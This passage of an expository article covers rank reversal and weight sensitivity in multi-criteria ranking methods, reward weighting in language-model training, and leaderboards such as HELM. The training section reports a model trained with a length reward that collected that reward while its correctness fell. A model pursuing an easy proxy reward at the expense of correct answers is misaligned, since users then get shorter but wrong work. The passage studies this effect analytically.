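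Shyur and Shih (2024) used the same aircraft with min-max normalisation and compared three ways of measuring distance. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps on the separate objectives. With this measure, d⁺ and d⁻ add up to the same total for every option, so TOPSIS gives the same ranking as a weighted sum, and moving the reference points cannot change it. The normalisation can still reverse rankings, as in the first section's calculation, where the fourth aircraft passes the second when the newcomer's range is about twice the previous best. With straight-line distance, the newcomer's range has to reach between 2.5 and 2.6 times the previous best for this to happen.

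The third measure, Chebyshev distance, counts only the largest gap. It kept the second aircraft ahead of the fourth throughout, but it tied the second and third aircraft for first place, because each was best on one objective and worst on another and the measure ignores everything else. Shyur and Shih also find that reversals remain possible under Chebyshev distance in three of the six cases they examine.

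Both papers derive a condition for rank reversal under straight-line distance. Suppose P leads Q, and a newcomer sets a new best score on one objective. Shih and colleagues conclude that Q can overtake P only if P was ahead of Q on that objective. The 2024 paper calls the possibility of a reversal "negligible" when P is behind or level on that objective. Both add that a reversal requires P and Q to be nearly tied to begin with.

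The condition about the objective is correct for a weighted sum. Stretching the scale of an objective on which P is behind only reduces P's disadvantage, and an objective on which the two are level doesn't affect the gap between their scores. But this reasoning doesn't apply to TOPSIS, as the following example with three equally weighted objectives shows.

| Option | Scores | Closeness, without H | Closeness, with H |
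|---|---|---|---|
| E | (5, 5, 10) | 0.634 | 0.446 |
| F | (10, 0, 10) | 0.586 | 0.467 |
| G | (0, 10, 0) | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| H | (0, 0, 30) | | 0.414 |

E and F have the same score on the third objective, and H triples the best score there. The published condition implies that E should stay ahead of F, but F overtakes it. H ties for last. The worst score on every objective is 0, so min-max scaling and dividing by the best score give the same numbers, and the example applies to both papers. The example also works if E scores 9 on the third objective and so starts behind F on it.

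E is a compromise between the first two objectives, so it is moderately close to both reference points. F is excellent on one and useless on the other, so it is further from both. Their shared top score on the third objective moves both options away from the worst point, which raises E's closeness more because its other distances are shorter. When H reduces that shared score to a third of the maximum, E loses more closeness than F. In a weighted sum, E and F would tie with or without H. TOPSIS can therefore reverse the ranking of two options by rescaling an objective on which they don't differ, which no weighted sum can do.

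Rankings can also reverse without a near-tie. Shih and colleagues suggest checking for reversals when the gap in closeness is below 0.001, but their own example starts with a gap of 0.0024. In the 2024 paper, the second aircraft led the fourth by 0.586 to 0.497 under straight-line distance and still lost its lead, although that required adding a much more extreme option.

Shih and colleagues also doubt an earlier example of reversal by Wang and Luo, because none of its four options dominates another and each could come first under some set of weights. This isn't a good reason to discount the example, since Shih and colleagues themselves point out that a dominated option can never overtake the option that dominates it. Every reversal therefore involves two options that each lead under some weights, and it counts as a reversal because their order changes while the weights stay the same.

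Their remedy is to fix both reference points in advance by adding a fictitious option with the most extreme scores and leaving it out of the final ranking. The raw scores that count as 1 and 0 on the normalised scale must be fixed, not just the normalised values of the reference points, which were already 1 and 0 throughout the example with E and F. This works only while no real option has a raw score outside the fixed range.

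### Five types of reversal and three tests

Worked examples show that reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Measuring that requires a definition that software can check. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, list five types of rank reversal from a 2018 literature review by Aires and Ferreira:

- Type I: the order changes when someone adds or removes an irrelevant option.
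- Type II: the best option changes when a worse option replaces one of the losers.
- Type III: adding or removing an irrelevant option makes the results intransitive, so that X beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z beats X.
- Type IV: the rankings of smaller groups of options conflict with the ranking of the whole set.
- Type V: the order changes when someone removes an objective on which all the options tie.

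Adding D to the min-max example causes a type I reversal, as does cloning B in Belton and Gear's example. Lowering D's safety score from 50 to 0 while keeping D in the set causes a type II reversal. Deleting the sub-objective in Finan and Hurley's example causes a type V reversal.

In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) had already proposed three tests, covering types II and IV, to judge ranking methods without knowing which option is best.

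1. Replace a losing option with a worse one and keep the weights the same. The winner should stay first, and the unchanged options should keep their order.
2. Use the method to rank the options two at a time. The results should be transitive.
3. Combine the results for the pairs into one ranking. It should match the original.

They applied these tests to ELECTRE II and III, which belong to a family of methods that compare options in pairs, in effect by tallying the objectives that favor each one. Both methods failed all three tests. In one case, a real choice among five sites for a wastewater treatment plant in Ireland, ELECTRE II failed the first test when they replaced the third-ranked site with one that scored a point lower on all seven criteria.

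### What the audit measured

Researchers have cited the three tests more than 700 times, but Cabral and colleagues found no software that fully implemented them. They added the tests to Scikit-Criteria, an open-source Python library for ranking methods. They collected 27 combinations of method and dataset from the publications behind 20 ranking methods, including TOPSIS. They followed each publication's own procedure and worked backwards from the reported results when a step was missing.

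| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The top option stays first when a losing option gets worse | 26 (96.3%) | 1 (3.7%) |
| 2. The results for pairs are transitive | 23 (85.2%) | 4 (14.8%) |
| 3. The ranking rebuilt from pairs matches the original | 14 (51.9%) | 13 (48.1%) |

The first result, 96.3%, shows that winners usually survive small changes to the losing options, but it is little evidence of how they fare when an extreme option is added. The software worsens one losing option at a time by a random amount on each criterion. That amount can't exceed the option's difference from the next option down, and a similar limit applies to the last option. The min-max ranking of A, B and C would pass, because the permitted changes never push a safety score below 50, and A overtakes B only if the lowest safety score falls below 26.7. Yet adding D reverses A and B. The 96.3% also doesn't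 cover the second half of Wang and Triantaphyllou's test, which requires the other unchanged options to keep their order.

The 14.8% in the transitivity result refers to separate runs of the method on two options at a time, whose results can contradict one another. A method that gives each option a single score can't produce a cycle within one ranking, because the scores put the options in order.

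Min-max shows how this happens. With only two options, it scores the better one 1 and the worse one 0 on each objective, however small the difference. The comparison becomes a vote among the objectives, as in the first section's tie between A and B. Take three equally weighted objectives and the options X = (3, 1, 2), Y = (2, 3, 1) and Z = (1, 2, 3). X beats Y on two objectives, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. This is the cycle that Condorcet found in majority voting, but the three options tie when min-max scores them together.

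Cabral and colleagues found one such cycle when they used TOPSIS to rank nine cryptocurrencies on six measures of return and risk. Bitcoin stayed first in every run of the first test. Among the three currencies just below it, BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ethereum, and Ethereum beat BNB. The same cycle appeared whether they calculated the measures over 7 days or 15. They took this as a sign that the cycle comes from the aggregation method.

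The cycle may come from changing weights rather than from TOPSIS's distances. The procedure sets the weights by entropy, which gives more weight to measures on which the options differ more. When the software runs the whole procedure on a pair of currencies, it recalculates the weights from those two alone. Comparing the two time windows doesn't show which explanation is right, because the windows overlap and use the same weighting rule.

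The most striking figure, 48.1%, comes from the third test, which is the strictest. Four of its 13 failures follow automatically from failing the second test. In the other nine, the pairwise comparisons gave a consistent order that differed from the original ranking. Cabral and colleagues explain that many methods take their scales or reference points from all the options present, so scoring the options together can give a different order from scoring them two at a time.

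This is direct evidence that the rankings depend on the option set, in examples that the methods' inventors chose. But the figure doesn't mean that adding or removing one option would change half of all published rankings. The test removes all but two options, which is about as large a change as possible. A single mismatched pair also fails the whole ranking, and a ranking of nine options contains 36 pairs. The 27 showcase examples aren't a random sample of real decisions, either. None of the three tests adds a new option to the full set, although people have argued most about that kind of reversal. The library includes a check that adds a clone, but the audit didn't use it.

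*Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders* (Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues, 2021) reports that public buyers often combine a weighted sum with relative scoring, which allows rank reversal. A bid with no chance of winning can then determine which of two other companies gets the contract.

### Which deletions matter

Simulations can test far more rankings than an audit of published examples. Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024), in *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal, tie making, and tie breaking*, compared 30 versions of 12 methods. They deleted options from different positions in the ranking and counted new ties and broken ties separately from full reversals, so a move from first place to joint first did not count as a reversal.

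In methods that use scores on each criterion, such as TOPSIS, deleting the first or last option was more likely to disturb the ranking than deleting one from the middle. The reverse was true of methods that use pairwise comparisons, such as AHP.

The result for scores fits the mechanism described above. The options at the top and bottom of a ranking are more likely to have the best or worst score on some objective, so removing one of them is more likely to change a scale or a reference point. Casually removing the last-placed option is therefore risky with such a method, though people often drop it first because it seems irrelevant.

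### Does instability show that the method is faulty?

Wang and Triantaphyllou treat a failed test as a reason to doubt a method. Figueira and Roy (2009) replied in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities…"* that the tests had identified some limitations of ELECTRE, but that its results called for a different interpretation. Cabral and colleagues summarize Figueira and Roy's view as being that the instability reflects the poorly determined margins in purely ordinal data, which give the order of the options on each criterion but not meaningful distances between them. On this view, a decision aid isn't meant to uncover an existing true ranking.

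The way ELECTRE works helps explain the reply. Bernard Roy devised the first version in 1965. *Electre Methods* (2005), a survey he and Figueira wrote with Vincent Mousseau, explains that one option outranks another if criteria with enough combined weight support it and no other criterion opposes it too strongly. Two options can also be incomparable. These relations need not be transitive, partly because of voting cycles like the one among X, Y and Z. Wang and Triantaphyllou's second test therefore requires transitivity, which ELECTRE's pairwise relations don't guarantee.

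ELECTRE also allows for imprecise data by letting users set a threshold below which a difference on a criterion doesn't count as a preference. This is a sensible response to close results such as 0.3800 against 0.3776, where treating the two aircraft as equivalent would have left no strict order to reverse. However, users have to choose the thresholds, and according to the survey these have no true values.

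But weak data can't explain most of the reversals in TOPSIS. F overtakes E because H changes the scale, and the scores of E and F are already exact, so better data about them wouldn't prevent the reversal. The same is true of A and B under min-max. Even if no true ranking exists, a buyer can reasonably object when the choice between two suppliers depends on whether a third supplier with no chance of winning submitted a bid.

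The reply does support reporting less than a full ranking when the evidence conflicts. Cabral and colleagues' software can do this by giving all the options in a cycle the same rank. In the cryptocurrency example, BNB, Litecoin and Ethereum then share second place behind Bitcoin, which doesn't help someone who needs to choose among those three. A shared rank also doesn't reveal reversals like the one between E and F, where each ranking looks consistent until a new option is added.

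## Small changes in the weights

Adding D to the first section's three answers put A ahead of B with the weights unchanged. Changing the weights can do the same without D. Give helpfulness a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w. Without D, A's normalised scores are (1, 0) and B's are (0.625, 1), so A's total is w and B's is 0.625w + (1 − w). The totals are equal at the *break-even weight*, where w is 1/1.375, or about 0.727. A scores higher than B only when w is above this value.

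If one option leads by g₁ on the first objective and trails by g₂ on the second, both measured after normalisation, then

break-even weight of the first objective = g₂ / (g₁ + g₂).

Without D, A leads by 0.375 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on safety. Adding D reduces the safety gap to 0.25, so the break-even weight on helpfulness falls to 0.25/0.625, or 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, adding D therefore changes A from losing to winning.

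As ratios, the two break-even points are 2.67 to 1 and 0.67 to 1. They differ by a factor of four because D makes the safety range four times as wide. So adding D at equal weights has the same effect on the comparison between A and B as leaving D out and changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

This makes it possible to check in advance whether a new option could change which existing option ranks highest. Suppose the winner of a min-max weighted sum stays ahead even when the ratio between any two weights changes by a factor of three. Then a new option can cause an existing one to overtake the winner only if the new option widens one objective's range more than three times as much as another's. B's lead fails this check because a factor of 2.67 is enough to reverse it.

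### Weights for a stated range

A point's effective weight depends on the range, so a weight of 0.5 for safety has no definite meaning without a stated range. Asking people how important safety is, without mentioning a range, does not determine what the weight means.

In swing weighting, a standard technique in decision analysis, the decision-maker compares objectives over stated ranges. The analyst states the worst and best levels of each objective, here 0 and 8 for helpfulness and 60 and 80 for safety. The decision-maker imagines an answer at the worst level on both, (0, 60), and chooses which objective they would rather raise to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The decision-maker then rates the other swing relative to it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

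Suppose they consider the two swings equally valuable. They give each swing 100 points, so the weights are 0.5 each, and 8 points of helpfulness are worth 20 points of safety. Adding D extends the safety swing to run from 0 to 80. Someone who values every safety point equally now gives that swing 400 points and helpfulness 100, so the weights become 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness. B leads A by 0.925 to 0.8, and D no longer affects which of them ranks higher.

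The decision-maker can avoid answering again by starting with a range wide enough for any likely option. Either way, they need to know what a safety score of 0 or 60 would mean in practice. The calculation assumes that each point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. If going from 0 to 20 matters more than going from 60 to 80, they have to value the levels in between as well.

### How far one weight can move

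Even carefully chosen weights are imprecise, so analysts check how much the weights can change before the ranking does. Triantaphyllou and Sanchez (1997), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multicriteria Decision-Making Methods*, developed a general method for doing this with weighted sums, weighted products and AHP. The analyst changes a single weight or score and checks whether the ranking changes, as Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998) explain in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*. An earlier method measured only how much the totals change, which doesn't show whether any options change places.

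For a weighted sum, the smallest change in one weight that brings two options level, as a percentage of that weight, is

(gap between the totals) / (gap between the normalised scores on that objective) × 100 / weight.

Without D, B leads A by 0.3125. The two objectives have equal weights, and to close that gap, the helpfulness weight must rise by 167% or the safety weight must fall by 62.5%. Both changes produce the same helpfulness-to-safety ratio of 2.67 to 1, so safety looks much more critical only because the changes are measured in percentages. With three or more objectives, such a difference can be real, because changing one weight does not change the ratios among the others.

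The current weight is in the denominator, so an objective with a small weight needs a larger percentage change if other things are equal, which they often aren't. In *Applying Data Driven Decision Making to rank Vocational and Educational Training Programs* (2024), a TOPSIS study, the objectives the ranking was most sensitive to were not simply those the experts had weighted most heavily. The study recommends calculating sensitivities before the experts choose their weights, so that they know where precision matters.

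*A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) applies the percentage formula to 85 retired coal sites in the United States, which make 3,570 pairs. It uses the smallest change for each objective to measure how critical that objective is. With so many pairs, some are probably almost tied, so a tiny minimum may only mean that two mediocre sites could swap places. Someone choosing a site needs to know the smallest change that would replace the top-ranked site.

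More options should generally mean smaller gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Haddad, Sanders and colleagues tested this in *Integrating Statistical Correlation with Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, using random problems with three to ten options and three to ten objectives. They used AHP on 1,053 problems and PROMETHEE II, which scores options by their wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, on 1,118. For each problem, they found what percentage change in the lowest weight altered the outcome.

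| Correlation of the required change with | AHP | PROMETHEE II |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | −0.230 | −0.171 |
| Number of objectives | +0.233 | +0.080 |

Rankings were slightly easier to upset when there were more options and slightly harder to upset when there were more objectives. The effects are weak, since none of these correlations accounts for more than about 5% of the variation. The result for objectives may come from varying only the lowest weight. With ten objectives that weight is usually tiny, so even a large percentage change barely affects the totals. Haddad and colleagues also left out problems in which no change to that weight altered the outcome.

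Studies of weights usually leave out reversals caused by new options, which is a serious gap. B would stay ahead of A at any helpfulness weight between 0.3 and 0.7, so an analyst might call the result robust even though adding option D would reverse it.

### Reporting a range of weights

An analyst can report a ranking along with the range of weights for which it holds. *Weight stability intervals for multi criteria decision analysis* shows how to calculate these ranges exactly for weighted sums, without simulation. The ranges can differ greatly within one problem. In *Multi-criteria decision support for planning and evaluation of performance of viral marketing*, the stability interval was 19.9% to 100% for the weight on a campaign's dynamics, but only 10.1% to 20.1% for the weight on its coverage. *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive multiple criteria decision making methods*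 (1995) finds the smallest change in the weights that would put a chosen option first.

Some break-even conditions are simple enough to state in words. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) reports that its preferred option wins unless cost has more weight than local jobs, customer satisfaction and two measures of queueing combined. A decision-maker can judge whether cost plausibly matters that much without choosing exact weights.

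Changing one weight at a time can miss reversals that occur only when several weights change together. *Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models* (Butler et al., 1997) therefore varies all the weights at once and analyses the results statistically. This shows how often each option wins, but those frequencies also depend on the option set. If every helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, B wins in 73% of cases without D and in 40% with it.

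In published tests, rankings range from very stable to fairly unstable when the weights change. In *Multicriteria Group Decision Making Based on Intuitionistic Normal Cloud*, the top two suppliers kept their places in all 60 runs, which changed individual weights by up to 50%. *Identifying the Most Efficient Natural Fibre for Common Commercial Building Insulation Materials* concludes that its method is sensitive to the weights, because every material changed rank at least once. However, sheep wool came first in 84 of the 90 scenarios, and lost first place only when the weight of the most important objective was reduced by at least half. Someone who only wants the best material could reasonably consider this result stable.

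*Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) found larger shifts when it ranked papers on five equally weighted criteria. It measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings. Halving one criterion's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered tau to 0.733, while raising the weight to 0.3 lowered it only to 0.943. Both changes are 50%, but the cut is larger relative to the other weights. After those adjust to keep the sum at 1, the cut changes the weight's ratio to each of them by a factor of 2.25, and the increase changes it by a factor of 1.71.

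### Training a model to be right and brief

When developers train a model on a weighted sum of rewards, the effect of the weights on the answers it learns to produce can be hard to predict. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics with two rewards. A correct final answer earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments) earned another. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. They did this with both GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalising, and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them.

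They then tested a version of the length reward that the model received only when its answer was also correct. The table gives the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Before this training, the model got 55.4% of answers right and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time.

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
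| For any short answer | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Only if correct | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving its weight hardly affected length. The share of overlong answers clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and it stayed below 5%. Liu and colleagues also point out that cutting the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 sometimes made overlong answers rarer. This is weak evidence of erratic behaviour, because the fall from 2.5% to 2.3% amounts to about one of the 480 answers sampled (16 for each of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME). Accuracy under GRPO, by contrast, rose with each cut in the weight, from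 50.2% to 53.3%.

Their explanation is that a model often concentrates on the easier objective, whatever its weight. Shortening an answer is easier than getting it right, because the model can do it without solving the problem. When they trained a smaller model, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

Even a low length weight may be too high. Suppose that on a hard question a long answer has a 10% chance of being right and a short one has a 2% chance. The long answer earns 0.10 on average and the short one earns 0.02 plus the full length weight, so the short answer earns more whenever that weight is above 0.08.

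The AIME results allow a similar estimate. At a length weight of 0.25, the GDPO model trained with the conditional reward was right 3.0 percentage points more often than the one trained with the ordinary reward, but its answers were too long 28.9 points more often. The ordinary reward would be higher for the more accurate model only if the length weight were below 3.0/28.9, or about 0.10, and all four weights tested were higher. The estimate is rough, because AIME isn't the training set and normalisation changes the effective weights, but it suggests that the model trained with the ordinary reward was mostly doing what the weighted sum rewarded. The experiment doesn't show that an easy objective takes priority whatever its weight, since Liu and colleagues tried nothing below 0.25.

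### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The conditional reward removes the incentive to be brief and wrong. On the same hard question, a short answer now earns 0.02 × (1 + length weight), which exceeds 0.10 only if the weight is above 4. Brevity therefore has little influence on questions where shortening the answers would eliminate most of the correct ones.

At equal weights, switching to the conditional reward raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's AIME accuracy also rose, but its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks stayed at 68.3% while its share of overlong answers rose from 0.9% to 10.7%. On MATH, an easier benchmark, only 1.4% of the GDPO model's answers exceeded the limit. This fits the calculation, since short answers lose less accuracy on easier problems.

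Liu and colleagues write that conditioning makes the model "always maximize the human-prioritized reward first". This is true when comparing two finished answers, since every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one if the weight is positive, but training can still favor answers that are less likely to be correct. If a long answer is right 50% of the time and a short one 40%, a length weight of 1 gives the short one an average reward of 0.8 and the long one 0.5. Training would favor the short answer at any length weight above 0.25, despite its lower accuracy.

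They also report that behaviour followed the weights more predictably with the conditional reward. This was true under GRPO, where the share of overlong answers on AIME rose each time the weight fell, from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO, nearly all of the increase came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, and the share then stayed at about 32%. The conditional reward is still the better choice when correctness matters more, but developers would have to measure the effect of each weight instead of assuming that halving a weight halves its influence.

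### A ranking that barely moves

The choice of weights affects a ranking much more when objectives conflict, as accuracy and brevity do on hard problems, than when they rise and fall together. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that require calling outside tools. It used nine metrics, three computed by formula and six scored from 1 to 5 by another language model. It divided those six scores by 5 and averaged all nine metrics equally. These scales don't depend on which models are included, so adding a fourteenth couldn't reorder the others.

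Cao and colleagues recalculated the ranking after dropping each metric in turn, after giving the formula-based and judged groups equal weight, after splitting the judged metrics into two groups, and after replacing the mean with the median. Kendall's tau never fell below 0.974. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so at most one pair changed places in any recalculation. The same three models always took the top three places.

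Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, in eighth and ninth place, swapped when the two groups got equal weight. Gemini-3-Flash is ahead by 0.022 on the average judged metric and behind by 0.032 on the average formula-based one, so the two models tie when the formula-based group has a weight of 0.41. The published average gives that group 0.33, which puts Gemini-3-Flash ahead, and equal weighting gives it 0.5, which puts DeepSeek-V3.2 ahead.

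Most of the other pairs are much further from break-even, partly because the gaps between the models are large. First-placed Claude Opus 4.6 beats last-placed Qwen-3.5-9B on seven of the nine metrics, mostly by wide margins. Qwen does better on step efficiency, a measure of how few turns a model takes, because it makes few tool calls. If the other metrics shared the remaining weight equally, step efficiency would need about 85% of the total weight for Qwen to overtake Claude.

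The judged metrics also largely agree with one another. Ranking the models on those six alone changes the order of only one pair, Kimi 2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Ranking them on the three formula-based metrics alone changes much more, and lifts Llama-3.3-70B from twelfth to eighth, because two of those metrics give higher scores to models that do little. The ranking is stable under moderate changes to the weights, but it wouldn't hold if most of the weight went to efficiency.

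When one option dominates another, there is no break-even weight, and the closer a pair is to dominance, the less the weights matter. But a ranking that holds when the weights change can still rest on unreliable scores. None of the changes Cao and colleagues made to the weights altered the order of the top three, but when they replaced the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tau fell to 0.949 and GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 in second place.

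## Language-model leaderboards that compare models with one another

Unlike FinTrace, many leaderboards score each model by how many of the others it beats, so every score depends on which other models are listed. Here the models are the options and the tasks are the objectives. The best-known of these leaderboards is HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* to make the capabilities and risks of language models easier to see. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that HELM ranked models by *mean win rate* instead of an average score because its tasks use metrics on different scales.

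### Counting wins

A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models it beats. A model that comes third out of 11 beats eight of the other ten, so its win rate is 0.8. The mean win rate is the average of a model's win rates over the tasks. Scoring models this way is the first section's rank-based normalisation with equal weights.

Mean win rate is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. On each ballot, the Borda count gives the last of n candidates no points, the next-to-last one point, and so on up to n − 1 for the first. If each task is treated as a ballot and no models tie, a model's points on a task equal the number of models it beats, so the Borda count and mean win rate produce the same ranking. If models tie, the ranking can depend on whether a tie counts as a win, half a win or nothing.

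In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) show how adding a model to such a leaderboard can change the ranking of the models already on it. Their example starts with three models evaluated on nine tasks, then adds a fourth model.

| Tasks | Order of the three models | Order with Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
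| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1, 2 and 3 rank in the same order relative to one another on every task. Zhang and Hardt divide each model's wins by the number of tasks times the number of models, counting the model itself.

| Model | Mean win rate, three models | Mean win rate, four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/27 | 16/36 |
| 2 | 10/27 | 19/36 |
| 3 | 7/27 | 9/36 |
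| 4 | | 10/36 |

Models 1 and 2 initially tie, and adding Model 4 puts Model 2 ahead. The paper gives 17/36 for Model 1, which is an error but doesn't change the order. Four models form six pairs, so nine tasks produce 54 wins in total, and 17 wins for Model 1 would bring the total to 55.

As in the first section, adding a model changes the gap between two models' ranks on a task only if the new model ranks between them. Model 4 ranks between Models 1 and 2 on tasks 5 to 7, where Model 2 is ahead, so Model 2 gains three more wins than Model 1 does. A model that came last on every task would leave all the gaps unchanged.

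Model 4 is also a dominated option. It ranks directly below Model 2 on all nine tasks, so it is in effect a slightly worse copy of Model 2. Each such copy gives Model 2 nine more wins but Model 1 only six, because Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks. Adding copies can therefore reverse a ranking as well as break a tie. If Models 1 and 2 were the only entrants, Model 1 would lead by 6 wins to 3, but adding two slightly worse copies of Model 2 would put Model 2 ahead by 21 to 18. With enough copies, a model can overtake any rival that it beats on at least one task.

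This can happen without anyone cheating. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a lighter version of the leaderboard, included Llama 2 in three sizes and four versions of Claude. Smaller or older versions often do somewhat worse than the best model in their family on most tasks, so they can help that model in the same way as copies.

### How far real leaderboards move

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios (groups of tasks) and found that removing a low-ranked model can change which model leads. This can happen because a model that ranks low overall can still place between the leaders on a task that one of them does badly. The leaders were also close enough that when Perlitz and colleagues resampled the scenarios, neighbouring models at the top changed places about 22% of the time.

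To look for the worst case, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each leaderboard (13 of 67 for HELM's accuracy ranking) and ranked them only against one another. An algorithm then searched the remaining models for the group whose addition would change that order most. On more than half of the 11 rank-based benchmarks they tested, adding the group moved at least one model by half the length of the ranking or more.

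The effect is smaller than it sounds because seven of the 11 benchmarks come from HEIM, a version of HELM for image generators that covers only 26 models. The top fifth is then five models, and half the length of their ranking is two places. The algorithm also chose the added models to disrupt the ranking, so models added in the ordinary way should usually change it less. The experiment shows that the order among leading models depends on which weaker models are listed, but it doesn't measure how often this changes a leaderboard in practice.

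Zhang and Hardt also found that a benchmark's overall ranking was less stable when its tasks ranked the models more differently. They call this difference diversity and measured it on a scale from 0, when every task gives the same ranking, to 1, when the rankings are unrelated. Across the rank-based benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.61 with the share of pairs that the added models reversed. A positive correlation is expected because only pairs with a trade-off can reverse, and there are none when every task gives the same ranking.

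Zhang and Hardt report a stronger correlation, 0.96, for seven benchmarks that average scores, but they used a different test for these. Adding a model doesn't affect the other models' averages, so they altered the tasks instead, replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on a task by the same factor, which is equivalent to lowering the task's weight. The result therefore concerns sensitivity to extreme changes in weight, by a factor of 100 or more.

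| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (top 100 models) | 0.82 | 54% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE test similar language skills, while the Open LLM Leaderboard mixes common sense, mathematics and science. Even milder reweighting changed the Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking substantially. When at least half of the answers on each task stayed correct, no weight changed by more than a factor of two relative to another, yet 13% of model pairs reversed order and one model moved about 45 places. Averaging scores prevents new models from reversing the order of existing ones, but the ranking on a diverse benchmark still depends heavily on the task weights.

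### Arrow's theorem and arbitrary scales

No better formula for combining ranks would solve the problem completely. Zhang and Hardt restate Arrow's theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. It says that no rule that turns task rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the overall order regardless of the others.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
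- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each task, whatever other models are listed.
- The rule gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate fails only the condition about other models, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using scores instead of ranks doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if each task's scale is arbitrary, meaning that anyone may change its zero point and its unit without changing the result. Scores show how far apart the models are, but rescaling changes that distance. Suppose Model 1 leads Model 2 by 2 points on a coding task. Multiplying all the coding scores by 50 turns this into a lead of 100 points. Because rescaling can turn any lead on a task into a lead of any other size, a rule that compares two models using only their scores can depend only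 on which model is ahead on each task. That makes it a rule about ranks, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

With a third model, the gaps between scores on a task can be compared. If Model 1's lead over Model 2 is half its lead over Model 3, it stays half under any change of unit or zero point. Min-max and z-scores rely on such ratios, so rescaling a task doesn't affect them, but adding or removing a model can. A rule can avoid being affected by either rescaling or a change in the set of models only by fixing how many points on one task count as much as one point on another.

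Zhang and Hardt, citing Sen, raise the same objection to averaging scores. They add that it can still apply when the scales look similar. If points are easier to gain on one task than on another, a plain average rewards progress on the easier task more.

### Majority votes between two models

Another rule, pairwise majority, compares two models at a time and ranks the one that wins on more tasks higher. Other models can't affect this comparison, so the rule satisfies independence. But it can produce cycles like the one Condorcet found. In Zhang and Hardt's example, Model 1 beats Model 2 by six tasks to three, Model 2 beats Model 3 by seven to two, and Model 3 beats Model 1 by five to four.

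In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) find such cycles in real data. They use HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and treat metrics rather than tasks as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They search sets of three metrics and find a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

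Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but again lets a third model change the order of two others. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it widened GPT-3.5's lead in the speed ranking. The search found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

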